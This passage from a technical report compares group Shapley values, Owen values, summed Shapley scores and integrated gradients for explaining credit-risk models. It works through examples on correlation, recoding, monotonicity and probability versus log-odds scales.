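The second condition can fail even when the model is very simple. Suppose the log-odds depend only on utilisation and rise by 1 for each standard deviation. Utilisation and the two late-payment counts follow a joint normal distribution in which each pair has correlation ρ, and the applicant is one standard deviation above average on all three. Under the conditional value function, late payment gets a score because it helps to predict utilisation. Given one count, expected utilisation is ρ standard deviations above average, and given both, it is 2ρ/(1 + ρ) standard deviations above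 average.

The group Shapley value of late payment is half of the latter figure, ρ/(1 + ρ). The summed attribution is larger by

ρ² / [ 3(1 + ρ) ].

This gap grows from 0.003 at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.06 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 0.9. At 0.9, late payment scores 0.62 if we add up the scores of its columns and 0.47 if we score them jointly, out of a total of 1. Adding up the scores would make late payment look more important than utilisation, the only feature the model uses.

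The second condition is unnecessary for the baseline and marginal value functions because they do not account for correlations. Independence between groups has another benefit. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues point out that it makes the groups' conditional and marginal scores equal, so one no longer has to choose between the two value functions.

Chen and colleagues scored features for the refused 30-year-old described at the start of this report. Their model used all ten features of the Give Me Some Credit data, which they put in six groups. Utilisation had the highest score of any single feature, while late payment was the highest-scoring group by every method. Late payment had much more weight under the Owen values than under the summed Shapley values or the summed integrated gradients. Because Chen and colleagues used a baseline value function, the gap between the Owen and Shapley totals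 must come from interactions in the model, not from correlations in the data.

### How far the two methods diverge in simulations

Jullum and colleagues write that real applications rarely meet their two conditions. To test what happens when the conditions fail, they simulated ten normally distributed features and grouped them in two ways, first into three groups of four, four and two features, and then into five pairs. Any two features had the same correlation, set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. For each of 100 test points, they computed the average absolute difference between a group's summed score and its joint score, using the conditional value function and models scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

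The first three models were linear. One had no interactions, one added products of features from the same group, and one added products of features from different groups. The gap between the two methods grew with the correlation in all three, but the products of features from different groups had no visible effect. This is consistent with the first condition, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Each product involved one feature from each of two groups, and both methods split such a term in half when features are independent.

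The other three models replaced the linear terms with cosines and the products with a more complicated interaction, ab + ab² + ba². Without interactions between groups, the results resembled those of the linear models. When groups did interact, the gap was already large for independent features and did not grow as the correlation increased.

Numerical error is a likelier explanation for this than non-linear interactions between groups, the explanation Jullum and colleagues give. Interactions between groups can make the methods' scores differ, as the −6 piece shows, but each term here still involves only one feature from each of two groups, so with independent features the exact scores must agree. Jullum and colleagues estimated each conditional expectation from 1,000 random draws, and they note that this keeps the measured gap above zero even where the theorem implies it should be zero. Terms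 with squares give noisier estimates than plain products.

A last experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. A weak correlation between groups produced only a small gap, despite the strong correlation within them. This fits the formula above, in which the gap shrinks with the square of the correlation. With three groups, every increase in the between-group correlation widened the gap, but with five pairs only a strong correlation did.

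The gaps were generally larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that summed scores vary more when a group has more features. The gaps may also be larger because the same output is split among fewer groups, so each group has a larger score and more room for an absolute difference.

They conclude that there is no reason to prefer the summed score, since it is not a proper Shapley value of the group and takes longer to compute. However, summing lets readers regroup features without running the model again. Joint scoring needs a new calculation for each partition, and its scores under different partitions are not comparable.

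### Computing the scores

An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every set of players. With 50 features there are 2⁵⁰ sets, about a million billion. If the 50 features form five groups, the group Shapley value needs only 2⁵, or 32 sets. Jullum and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of more than 10¹³. Summing attributions doesn't reduce the computation, because it requires a score for every feature first.

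The saving matters most for conditional scores, where each set needs its own estimate of the remaining features given the known ones. One of the estimation methods in *shapr*, an R package by Jullum and colleagues, fits a separate model for every set except the empty and the full one, which means 62 models for six features but 14 for four groups. The saving matters less for marginal scores of tree ensembles. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm, TreeSHAP, avoids the exponential growth by using the structure of the trees.

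Owen values require an intermediate number of comparisons. To score one feature, we combine every set of other groups with every set of other features in its own group. With five groups of ten features, this comes to 2⁴ × 2⁹ = 8,192 comparisons per feature. Even with grouping, exact computation is not always possible. In an example from Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, with 200 features in 30 groups, even the group Shapley value involves about 2³⁰ sets, or a billion.

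To get group scores from *shapr*, the user passes a named list of the features in each group to the `group` argument of `explain()`. The package then returns one conditional score per group. By default, it evaluates every set of players (features or groups) if there are five or fewer players. With more, it samples sets in rounds until the estimated sampling error is small compared with the spread of the scores. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) provide an open-source implementation of Owen values and the other scores in their guide, *Dimensions of Power*. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) report in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that current versions of the SHAP software also include the Owen value, and warn that its usefulness depends critically on how the groups are defined.

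When there are too many sets, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues estimate the marginal Owen value by random sampling. For one late-payment count, a single draw works as follows:

1. Pick a random set of the other groups, using the Shapley weights for groups.
2. Pick a random set of the other late-payment counts, using the Shapley weights within the group.
3. Pick a random borrower from the data to supply the values of all features that remain unknown.
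4. Run the model with and without the applicant's own value for the count, and record the difference.

The average of these differences converges to the Owen value. Sets that contain only part of another group have zero weight, and sampling in two stages avoids drawing them. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

Other methods nest one approximation inside another. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains models that predict from a sequence of events, each with several features. It draws l sets of an event's features, estimates the whole event's Shapley value for each set from k samples, and computes the feature scores from those l estimates. Computation then grows with k × l instead of exponentially. *ShapBPT* (2026) applies the Owen idea to images, with groups nested inside larger groups,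 and evaluates only sets that don't split groups on other branches of the hierarchy.

Despite its name, the "Sampling Owen" method in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates ordinary Shapley values and takes no account of groups. It uses a different mathematical tool that Owen also invented.

### Matching the method to the question

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice with a fraud detector, a simple classifier they built on synthetic data with five signals: the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. The last three describe the login, and together they suggest that someone else has taken over the account. Naudot and colleagues therefore grouped these three and explained the classifier's output for account takeover.

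The ordinary Shapley value treated the five signals as separate contributors. The Owen value used the grouping stated by Naudot and colleagues to divide credit first between the groups and then among the login signals. A group Shapley value kept the login group's overall contribution but did not score the signals inside it.

The shift is larger in a hypothetical version where the classifier reports a takeover only when all five signals are present. Suppose the amount and the hour are each their own group, and the other three signals, including the VPN, form a third. Each signal's Shapley value is 1/5. The Owen value gives each group 1/3, so the amount rises to 1/3 and the VPN falls to 1/9. The real example uses synthetic data and a simple classifier, so it shows that stating a group can change the scores, but not how often the change would matter in practice.

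According to Naudot and colleagues, the ordinary Shapley value suits someone who wants to know which individual signals the model is most sensitive to. The sum of those scores is the total credit the members of a group receive when each is added separately. The group Shapley value measures how much the output changes, on average, when a whole characteristic, such as the login record or the history of late payment, becomes known. The Owen value measures the same change and also shows how the members contributed to it. An explanation that will name only "late payment" therefore needs the group Shapley value, while a developer who wants to know which of the late-payment counts matters most could use the Owen value.

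None of these scores shows how an applicant's estimate would change if the late payments disappeared from the file. In the three-feature game, it would fall by the full 10 points, because utilisation alone adds nothing. Naudot and colleagues call this the *counterfactual* index, and it is the only one in their guide that always equals the effect of removing a player. But it doesn't divide up the prediction. Removing utilisation instead would lower the estimate by 5 points, so the two effects add up to 15 points when there are only 10 to explain.

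## Features that could have been recorded in another way

Someone has to decide which features belong together before computing the group Shapley value or the Owen value. Chen and colleagues propose several tests based on what lenders know about their data. Under one of them, if a bank could have stored the same facts in other columns, its explanations should not depend on which columns it chose.

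For a single feature, Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement *affine scale invariance*. For example, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet the requirement, as long as you convert the baseline too (0 °C becomes 32 °F, not 0 °F). Chen and colleagues extend the requirement to recodings that mix several columns by adding or subtracting them, and the summed Shapley values don't meet this extended version.

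### Two ways to count late payments

Suppose a credit file has one column for payments less than three months late, one for payments more than three months late, and one for yearly income. The bank could replace the first column with the total number of late payments. It would lose nothing, because subtracting the longer delays from the total gives the shorter ones back. In the original columns, the example model is

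log-odds of default = −10 + (under three months) + 2 × (over three months) + income

and in the new columns the same model is

log-odds of default = −10 + (total) + (over three months) + income.

A payment more than three months late adds 2 in both versions, because in the new columns it counts once in the total and once on its own. Income raises the risk in this example, which would be odd in a real credit model but does not affect the argument.

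Take an applicant with 20 payments over three months late, none under three months, and an income of 20. (Chen and colleagues print 40 late payments in one place and 20 in another, but the Shapley and group Shapley values are approximately the same for both.) With a baseline of zero everywhere, the probability of default rises from almost 0 to almost 1, and the scores are approximately:

| | Under and over three months | Total and over three months |
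|---|---|---|
| First late-payment column | 0 | 1/3 |
| Over three months | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Income | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Late payment, Shapley values summed** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| Late payment, integrated gradients summed | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Late payment, group Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With the original columns, the applicant's count of shorter delays is zero and adds nothing, while either of the other two features is enough to make default almost certain. With the new columns, any one of the three features is enough. This is the case in the earlier table of refusal rules where splitting a characteristic raises its total to 2/3. Income loses a third of its score, even though its column is unchanged.

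The change arises because the explanation runs the model on partly filled files. When only the total is filled in, the file shows 20 late payments, none over three months late. When only the longer delays are filled in, it shows 20 payments over three months late out of a total of zero, which is impossible. In the original columns, that file would need minus 20 shorter delays.

The refused 30-year-old's file allows the same kind of recoding. It counts five, two and two late payments in three separate ranges, but a bank could just as naturally record nine payments at least 30 days late, four at least 60 days late and two at least 90 days late. There seems to be no reason why late payment should matter more in one version than in the other.

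How much the recoding matters depends on the model, however. The example above pushes the probability from one extreme to the other. In the earlier model, two payments 90 or more days late and a utilisation of 1 raised the probability of default from 5% to 50%. If we add a column for shorter delays with half the weight, and the applicant has none, switching to a total changes late payment's summed score only from 30.1 to 30.2 percentage points. In log-odds, the score does not change.

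### Why the joint score stays the same

Computing the group Shapley value involves running the model only on records where the late-payment columns all have the applicant's values or all have the baseline's. Each of these records means the same thing in any encoding.

The proof is short. Let q be a recoding that acts inside one group and that we can undo, and let f be the original model. The recoded model g first converts the columns back and then applies f. For any set T of known groups, let z be the file that takes the groups in T from the applicant and the rest from the baseline. Since q never mixes columns from different groups, recoding the applicant and the baseline first and then combining them gives q(z). The recoded value function is therefore

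g(q(z)) = f(q⁻¹(q(z))) = f(z),

which is the original one. Every group keeps its score, including the groups that q did not touch. Nothing here requires q to be linear, so the result also covers logarithms, ratios and any other recoding that we can undo.

The same holds for the conditional value function, because someone who knows the total and the longer delays knows exactly as much as someone who knows the shorter and longer delays. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) proved this before Chen and colleagues in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, both for smooth recodings of a feature with several components and for a category stored in several 0/1 columns.

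Amoukou and colleagues also simulated a model with three numerical features whose weights depended on a category with three possible values. They stored the category either in one column per value or in one fewer column, with zeros in every column representing the remaining value. When they summed the columns' scores, the sign of the total depended on the encoding and often differed from the sign of the category's score as a single feature. Across 1,000 new cases, the errors could be very large for almost every case. Summing the scores of a category's columns, as Hwang and colleagues do for race, is therefore risky, and Amoukou and colleagues recommend scoring the columns jointly.

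Integrated gradients pass the late-payment test for a different reason. Adding and subtracting columns keeps a straight line straight, so the path from the baseline to the applicant runs through the same files in both encodings. Income's score stays the same because neither its column nor the path has changed. The scores must still sum to the same total, so the combined score of the late-payment columns also stays the same.

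But integrated gradients give late payment 2/3 and the group Shapley value gives it 1/2. Both figures are stable, so we can't use stability to decide which better describes late payment's part in the prediction.

Grouping protects only the group's total from a change of encoding. For example, the Owen value gives the two late-payment columns 0 and 1/2 in the original encoding, and 1/4 each in the new one. A developer who uses Owen values to compare the members of a group will therefore get results that still depend on the choice of encoding.

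### Ratios and their denominators

Analysts often use ratios in financial models, and a ratio is harder to handle than a sum. Chen and colleagues take the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy from a company's total assets, retained earnings (profits it has kept instead of paying out) and sales. The model's log-odds are

−10 + 3 × assets + 4 × earnings + 5 × sales.

An analyst would probably store earnings divided by assets instead of earnings. The same model then has to multiply the ratio by assets to get earnings back:

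−10 + 3 × assets + 4 × assets × ratio + 5 × sales.

For a company with a value of 5 on all three original features, the ratio is 1. At the zero baseline, earnings and assets are both 0, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Chen and colleagues don't say how they handle this, but their figures for the ratio version hold only if 0/0 counts as 0. The table shows the combined score for assets and earnings under that convention and if 0/0 counted as 1 instead.

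| Assets and earnings together | Earnings stored | Ratio stored, 0/0 = 0 | Ratio stored, 0/0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, summed | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Group Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Chen and colleagues print the first figure as 0.66; it is 0.6655.)

The summed Shapley score falls under either convention. In the original columns, earnings alone make bankruptcy almost certain. A ratio has no effect until assets are known, because earnings can't be calculated from the ratio alone. Assets and sales therefore share the credit almost equally.

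For integrated gradients, the scores depend on the value chosen for 0/0, the ratio of earnings to assets at the start of the path. On the straight path in the original columns, earnings and assets grow in step, so their ratio is 1 throughout. If the ratio starts at 0 instead, then halfway along the path assets are 2.5 and the ratio is 0.5, so earnings are 1.25 instead of 2.5. The path is now curved in the original columns, which changes the scores. Setting 0/0 to 1 makes the path straight for this company, but a company whose earnings were half its assets would need 0/0 to be 1/2. The failure that Chen and colleagues report for integrated gradients is therefore real, but its size in their example depends on a choice they don't state.

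The proof for the group Shapley value doesn't cover a zero baseline, because the ratio can't be recovered when a company has no assets. The score is unaffected, though, because the model multiplies the ratio by assets of zero, which gives zero earnings whatever the ratio is. A baseline company with positive assets would avoid the problem.

Medical statisticians have a related worry about ratios. Mooldijk, Labrecque and colleagues (2024), in *Ratios in regression analyses with causal questions*, point out that a ratio is an interaction between one variable and the reciprocal of another. They fitted several regressions of blood pressure to data on 5,922 people. When body mass index (weight divided by height squared) was the only measure of body size, an extra kilogram appeared to raise blood pressure by 0.22 units in someone 1.57 metres tall and by 0.16 in someone 1.82 metres tall. When they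 added weight and height as separate terms, the two figures were reversed. These results concern regression coefficients, not attributions, but they support the view that a ratio's effect is hard to interpret apart from its components.

### Recodings that lose information or change the model

The guarantee for group scores holds only if both encodings carry the same information and use the same baseline and the same model. Ordinary data preparation often breaks at least one of these conditions, and there are examples in Chen and colleagues' treatment of the Give Me Some Credit data.

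The paper groups the debt ratio with monthly income because a bank could store monthly payments instead of the ratio. But it also sorts income into six brackets, numbered from 5 for the lowest to 0 for the highest. The 4 in the refused applicant's file probably means an income between $2,500 and $5,000, not exactly $4,000. With a debt ratio of 0.57, the applicant's monthly payments could be anywhere from about $1,400 to $2,850. The model's inputs no longer determine the payments, so the two encodings are not equivalent and the proof does not apply.

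The reversed numbering also changes what the zero baseline means. Group scores based on dollars would compare the applicant with someone who has no income, while scores based on brackets would compare the applicant with someone who earns at least $50,000 a month. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers don't state the baseline or if they present their scores as the only correct ones. They also advise checking that two explanations use the same output, baseline and division into features before concluding that the explanations disagree.

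Late-payment counts have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues cap them at four, so the 30-year-old's five payments that were 30 to 59 days late become four. If the bank first converted the counts to running totals of nine, four and two, the cap would change these to four, four and two. Converting back would then give zero payments 30 to 59 days late instead of four.

Hwang and colleagues show how much a loss of information can matter, even for a single column. For one person in their census data, they kept the model fixed and replaced the exact age with the median age of its range, one of twelve of equal width. Age's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Grouping features could not have prevented this, because age was already a single feature and the ranges had removed some of the information about it.

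In a separate experiment, they retrained the model on each new version of the age column, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Amoukou and colleagues warn that retraining on recoded data generally produces a different model, even if the recoding loses no information. In the late-payment example, this could happen with the *lasso*, a common kind of regression that keeps weights small by penalising the sum of their absolute values. The late-payment weights sum to 3 in the original columns (1 and 2) but only 2 in the new ones (1 and 1). The same predictions therefore carry a smaller penalty in the new columns, so training may lead to different predictions.

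*Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) describes this dependence for the columns of a category. The *group lasso* penalises each group's weights jointly, but that isn't enough to remove the dependence. According to *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018), the penalty has to apply to the group's combined contribution to the predictions, after subtracting its average. The group Shapley value avoids the problem in a similar way, because it depends only on the combined effect of a group's columns. But it can't remove differences between two trained models, so anyone testing an explanation for this kind of stability should convert the existing model instead of training a new one.

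### Where a group should end

Chen and colleagues recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit and could sensibly be recorded in more than one way. The late-payment counts qualify, but a late-payment count and an income don't, because their units differ and nobody would store their sum. Chen and colleagues also recommend grouping any ratio the model uses with its denominator, even when the units differ, as they do for a debt ratio, which has no unit, and income, which is in dollars.

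Their case for grouping the two loan counts in the credit data is weaker. They suggest open and closed loans, or open loans and all loans, as an alternative encoding, but the file has no count of closed loans. Property loans and all other loans would be a better example, if the count of open loans includes mortgages.

The test cannot help choose between groupings, because the proof above works for any partition, so every partition passes at group level. Putting the late-payment counts with age would pass, and so would putting all ten features in one group. The single group is the best protected, because no recoding can cross its boundaries, but its only score is the prediction minus the baseline output, so the applicant would learn nothing about the reasons for the prediction.

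The test is useful because it requires a judgement about which recodings are reasonable, which mathematics can't supply. *The marginality principle revisited* (Morris, van Smeden and Pham, 2023) recounts an exchange between the statisticians Dennis Lindley and J. A. Nelder. Lindley pointed out that recoding two yes/no factors can turn the effect of one factor into a pure interaction between them. Nelder replied that such procedures are well defined mathematically but "may not make any practical sense".

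Lindley's trick can shift credit from one feature to another. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a late payment and ignores utilisation. It could record whether utilisation is high and whether the applicant has exactly one of the two problems, and still work out who has paid late. The second column is "no" both for an applicant with both problems and for a baseline applicant with neither. That column therefore scores zero, and utilisation gets full credit for the refusal even though the bank ignores it. Only a group containing both columns would be safe from this recoding, but that is a poor reason to group them, because no bank would keep its records this way.

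Even ordinary recodings can make groups grow too large. In the bankruptcy example, Chen and colleagues leave sales outside the group of assets and earnings. But analysts also routinely divide sales by assets to measure how efficiently a company uses its assets. If the file stores this ratio instead of sales, the recoding combines a feature in the group with one outside it, and the group Shapley value is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Sales without assets now count as zero, so the score of assets and earnings rises from 0.50 to 1 and the score of sales drops from 0.50 to 0. The advice about denominators would put sales in the group too, leaving only one group.

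Not every ratio needs its denominator, either. Morris and colleagues give the example of heart rate, which is the number of beats divided by the time spent counting them. We learn nothing about the patient from knowing whether a nurse counted for 15 seconds or 60. They also note that which quantity counts as the ratio often depends on what someone measured. A car's speedometer, for example, shows speed directly, without distance or time. In the credit data, utilisation is a ratio, but the file contains neither its numerator nor its denominator, so the advice gives no feature to group it with.

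A bank can still get a definite result from the test if it first lists the recodings it would accept as equally good. The columns mixed by each recoding must be in the same group, and if two recodings share a column, all the columns they mix must be in one group. In the 30-year-old's file, switching to running totals mixes the three late-payment counts, so they belong together. The list would give no reason to add utilisation to that group, but a partition that did so would also pass the test.

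## Features that should push the same score upward

Chen and colleagues propose a second test, which compares scores before and after an applicant's record gets worse, whereas a recoding leaves the record unchanged. When an applicant misses another payment, the score for late payment should not go down. Features belong in one group if a rise in any of them should raise the score of the same characteristic. Summed scores can fail this test, at least when the explanation is in probabilities.

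### Two kinds of monotonicity

The test only makes sense for models that treat a worse record as a higher risk. A model f is *individually monotonic* in feature i if raising that feature never lowers the output:

f(xᵢ, rest) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, rest)

for every c > 0 and all values of the other features. *Strong pairwise monotonicity* compares two features. If i counts long payment delays and j counts short ones, it requires

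f(xᵢ, xⱼ + c, rest) ≤ f(xᵢ + c, xⱼ, rest).

One more long delay raises the estimated risk at least as much as one more short delay, whatever else is in the file. A weak version of this condition requires this only when the two counts start out equal.

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give a practical reason for the strong version. They trained a model on the Give Me Some Credit data with a separate function for each late-payment count. For an applicant with one payment 60 to 89 days late and one 90 or more days late, who then falls 30 days behind on another, the late-payment part of the log-odds is 3.9. If the applicant waits until that payment is 60 days late, this figure drops to 3.4, so paying later lowers the predicted risk. When Chen and Ye put the three counts into one joint function and enforced strong pairwise monotonicity, the two figures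 became 3.1 and 3.2, and the model was about as accurate as before.

Chen and colleagues turn both properties into requirements for group scores. A group's score must not fall when the value of a feature in which the model is individually monotonic increases. The score also must not fall when a unit moves from a less serious feature to a more serious one in the same group. The first requirement extends one that Friedman and Moulin set out in 1999 for single players in cost sharing. Baseline Shapley values satisfy the single-feature version, but summing them within a group can violate both group requirements.

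### More late payments and a lower score

Suppose a lender knows the number of an applicant's late payments, the amount overdue and a credit rating from an outside agency. The model is

log-odds of default = −10 + 10 × (late payments) + 10 × (amount overdue) − 10 × (credit rating)

and the baseline is zero for all three. One applicant has a value of 2 on every feature. Another differs only in having four late payments. For each set of known features, the estimated probability of default is approximately:

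| Known features | 2 late payments | 4 late payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments | 1 | 1 |
| Amount overdue | 1 | 1 |
| Credit rating | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments and amount | 1 | 1 |
| Late payments and rating | 0 | 1 |
| Amount and rating | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. Without the amount overdue, four late payments outweigh the credit rating, but two do not.

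Suppose the first applicant's features are added in this order: late payments, credit rating, amount overdue. The late payments raise the probability from 0 to 1, the rating lowers it back to 0, and the amount raises it to 1 again. The two late-payment features together get 2, twice the final probability. They also get 2 in the reverse order. In the other four orders they get 1, so their average is 8/6, or 1.33. The credit rating's average is −0.33.

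For the second applicant, the rating can't undo the effect of four late payments, so the first of those orders also gives 1. The rating's score rises to −0.17. The summed score drops to 7/6, or 1.17 (Chen and colleagues print 1.16), because the score for the amount overdue falls from 0.67 to 0.33, while the score for the number of late payments rises only from 0.67 to 0.83.

The group Shapley value leaves out the two orders in which the rating comes between the late-payment features, so late payment gets 1.00 and the rating gets 0.00 for both applicants. To five decimals, late payment's score rises from 0.99995 to 0.99998.

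### The same payments, longer overdue

The second counterexample keeps the number of late payments at six but makes some of them later. The model is

log-odds of default = −10 + 5 × (under three months late) + 10 × (over three months late) − 10 × (income).

At first the applicant has three payments of each kind and an income of 2. Then the three shorter delays become longer ones.

| Known features | 3 short, 3 long | 0 short, 6 long |
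|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Short delays | 0.99 | 0 |
| Long delays | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Short and long delays | 1 | 1 |
| Short delays and income | 0 | 0 |
| Long delays and income | 0.5 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Again, only the two orders with income in the middle make a difference. In the first file, income cancels either the whole effect of the short delays or half the effect of the long ones, and the remaining count then brings the probability back to 1. Late payment therefore gets 1.99 and 1.50 in these two orders and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.25. In the second file it gets 1 in every order, so the summed score falls from 1.25 to 1.00 even though the second record is worse.

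| | 2 late payments | 4 late payments | 3 short, 3 long | 0 short, 6 long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment, Shapley values summed | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Rating or income | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| Late payment, integrated gradients summed | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Rating or income | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Late payment, group Shapley value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
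| Rating or income | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second counterexample does not strictly meet the definition it is meant to illustrate, because the definition requires both late-payment counts to stay above the baseline. Adding one more short delay to each file meets this requirement, and the summed Shapley score still falls from 1.25 to 1.00.

Even without groups, integrated gradients can lower a feature's score when an increase in that feature raises the output. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* gives the example x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) with a baseline of zero. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the integrated-gradients score of x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The larger x₁ changes the direction of the straight path from the baseline, so the method measures sensitivity at different points. For the same change, the baseline Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.25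 to 0.38.

### Why the joint score cannot fall

The group Shapley value of late payment is an average of differences v(T ∪ G) − v(T), where G is the late-payment group and T is a set of other groups. A worse late-payment record does not change v(T), which uses the baseline for late payment. If the model is monotonic, v(T ∪ G) cannot fall, so neither can any of the differences or their average. *The Shapley group value* (2014) states the general property that a group's score cannot fall if its contribution to every set of outsiders is at least as large as before.

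For a summed score, the argument breaks down. With features 1 and 2 in the group and feature 3 outside it, the two Shapley values add up to

⅔ v(all) + ⅓ v(1, 2) + ⅙ v(1) + ⅙ v(2) − ⅙ v(1, 3) − ⅙ v(2, 3) − ⅓ v(3) − ⅔ v(none).

Raising feature 1 can increase v(1, 3), which has a minus sign in the formula for feature 2's attribution. Feature 1's attribution rises by a sixth of the increase, but feature 2's falls by a third of it because feature 2 now adds less to features 1 and 3.

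The guarantee for the joint score holds under the baseline and marginal value functions. It may not hold under the conditional value function, because a change in the late-payment record also changes what we expect the unknown features to be. If borrowers with many late payments tend to have smaller loans, learning of another late payment could lower both the expected risk and the joint score.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the scores inside the group. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* takes the function log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts more serious delays and x₂ counts less serious ones, and an applicant with four more serious delays and one less serious one. The baseline Shapley values are 2.7 and 1.3, or about 0.7 per more serious delay and 1.3 for the less serious one, so an applicant could conclude that more serious delays matter less. Integrated gradients give 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.8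 per more serious delay, which is slightly more than for the less serious one. The model has no other features, so the Owen values equal the Shapley values and would mislead in the same way.

### The groups in the Give Me Some Credit data

Chen and colleagues use the recoding and monotonicity tests to divide the ten features of this dataset into six groups:

| Group | Features | Reason for the group |
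|---|---|---|
| Late payment | The three late-payment counts | A bank could store running totals instead; another delay or a longer one should raise the score |
| Balance | Utilisation | Higher utilisation should raise the score |
| Income | Debt ratio, monthly income | The ratio has income as its denominator; a higher ratio or a lower income should raise the score |
| Loans | Open credit lines and loans, real estate loans | A bank could count the loans in other ways |
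| Dependents | Number of dependents | More dependents should raise the score |
| Age | Age | None of the tests applies |

Chen and colleagues keep balance, dependents and age as single features because they see no natural partner for them. In training, they enforced monotonicity for the late-payment counts, income and dependents, but not for utilisation or the debt ratio. Higher utilisation therefore raises the balance score only if the model happened to learn that pattern.

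As with the recoding test, we can't use this one to choose between partitions. Chen and colleagues' proof covers any group that contains the late-payment count, so under the group Shapley value an extra late payment can't lower a joint score for late payment and income. They still argue for keeping the two apart because an extra late payment need not raise the joint score. But the reason to separate them is that they are different characteristics, which we have to know before applying the test.

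Features with strong pairwise monotonicity don't always need to share a group, although Chen and colleagues state that they must. In data on heart-failure patients, Chen and Ye treat anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes as more serious than smoking. Under the rule, all four would get one joint score, although a patient would surely want to know which of them mattered. Grouping makes more sense for late-payment counts, because the same debt moves from one column to the next as it ages.

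The demonstration uses the refused 30-year-old, who had five payment delays of 30–59 days, two of 60–89 days and two longer ones. Chen and colleagues change one 30–59-day delay to a 60–89-day delay, so the counts become four, three and two. The score of the 60–89 count rises and the score of the 30–59 count falls under Shapley values, integrated gradients and Owen values. The total score for late payment falls when the Shapley values or integrated gradients are summed. It does not fall with the Owen values, which add up to the group Shapley value.

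Chen and colleagues don't discuss how their cap of four would affect this demonstration. If they applied it to these counts, the applicant's five was already recorded as four, and the change added a 60-day delay to the model's input instead of lengthening a 30-day one. The total still should not fall, but the example would then illustrate the first requirement, not the second.

The change may also have barely affected the prediction. In the model that Chen and Ye trained on the same data, a first late payment adds 1.7 (to one decimal place) to the log-odds whether it is 30 to 59 or 60 to 89 days late. If the model in the demonstration is similar, the correct response would be a tiny increase, and a small shift of credit between features would be enough to turn it into a decrease.

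This is one change to one applicant's file, and the other two cases are invented. Chen and colleagues don't count how many borrowers in the data would see a lower late-payment total after another missed payment. The examples show that summed scores can fail, but not how often they do.

### Probabilities and log-odds

All the failures so far concern probabilities, and in the invented cases these are extreme. The applicant with two late payments already has a default probability of 99.995%, so two more can hardly raise it. On the log-odds scale, both invented models are plain sums, and the summed Shapley values, summed integrated gradients and group Shapley values all agree:

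| Late payment's score in log-odds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two late payments become four | 40 | 60 |
| Three short delays become long | 45 | 60 |

The credit rating and income get −20 throughout. Recoding also no longer changes the scores in the previous section's examples. Late payment gets 40 and income gets 20 whichever late-payment columns the bank uses, and in the bankruptcy model, assets and earnings together get 35 with or without the ratio.

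The first kind of failure happens in an ordinary logistic regression only when the predicted probability is very high. In the formula for the summed score, v(1, 3) has a weight of ⅙ and v(all) a weight of ⅔, four times as much. A logistic regression's probability responds to a feature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼. For the ⅙ term to outweigh the other, p(1 − p) must therefore be below 1/16 for the complete file. In a logistic regression with two features in the group and one outside it, this means a default probability above 93% if both features in the group raise the risk. Few borrowers are likely to reach that probability in a dataset where under 7% default.

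Using log-odds would also have prevented the fall in the Give Me Some Credit demonstration. Chen and colleagues use a type of model there, from Chen and Ye, that adds a joint function of the late-payment counts to separate functions of the other features, then converts the sum to a probability. In log-odds, late payment's total would be the value of its joint function minus the value at the baseline, and this difference can't fall when the payment record gets worse. The reported decrease must therefore come from the conversion to probabilities.

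Other work has also found that explanations depend on the scale of the score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study logistic and probit regressions with two independent features. On the probability scale, a feature's Shapley value depends even on the variance of the other feature. Switching between log-odds and probability can change which feature matters most, or even the sign of a feature's Shapley value. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a medical triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper computes its Shapley values in log-odds for this reason.

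A bank may still have good reason to explain probabilities, for instance if it sets prices by expected losses. SHAP's documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* recommends log-odds for adding and subtracting evidence, and probabilities for readers who care about percentage points. In its example, one feature scores −6.0 in log-odds and −0.03 in probability, while another scores −0.5 and −0.11, so their ranking by size reverses.

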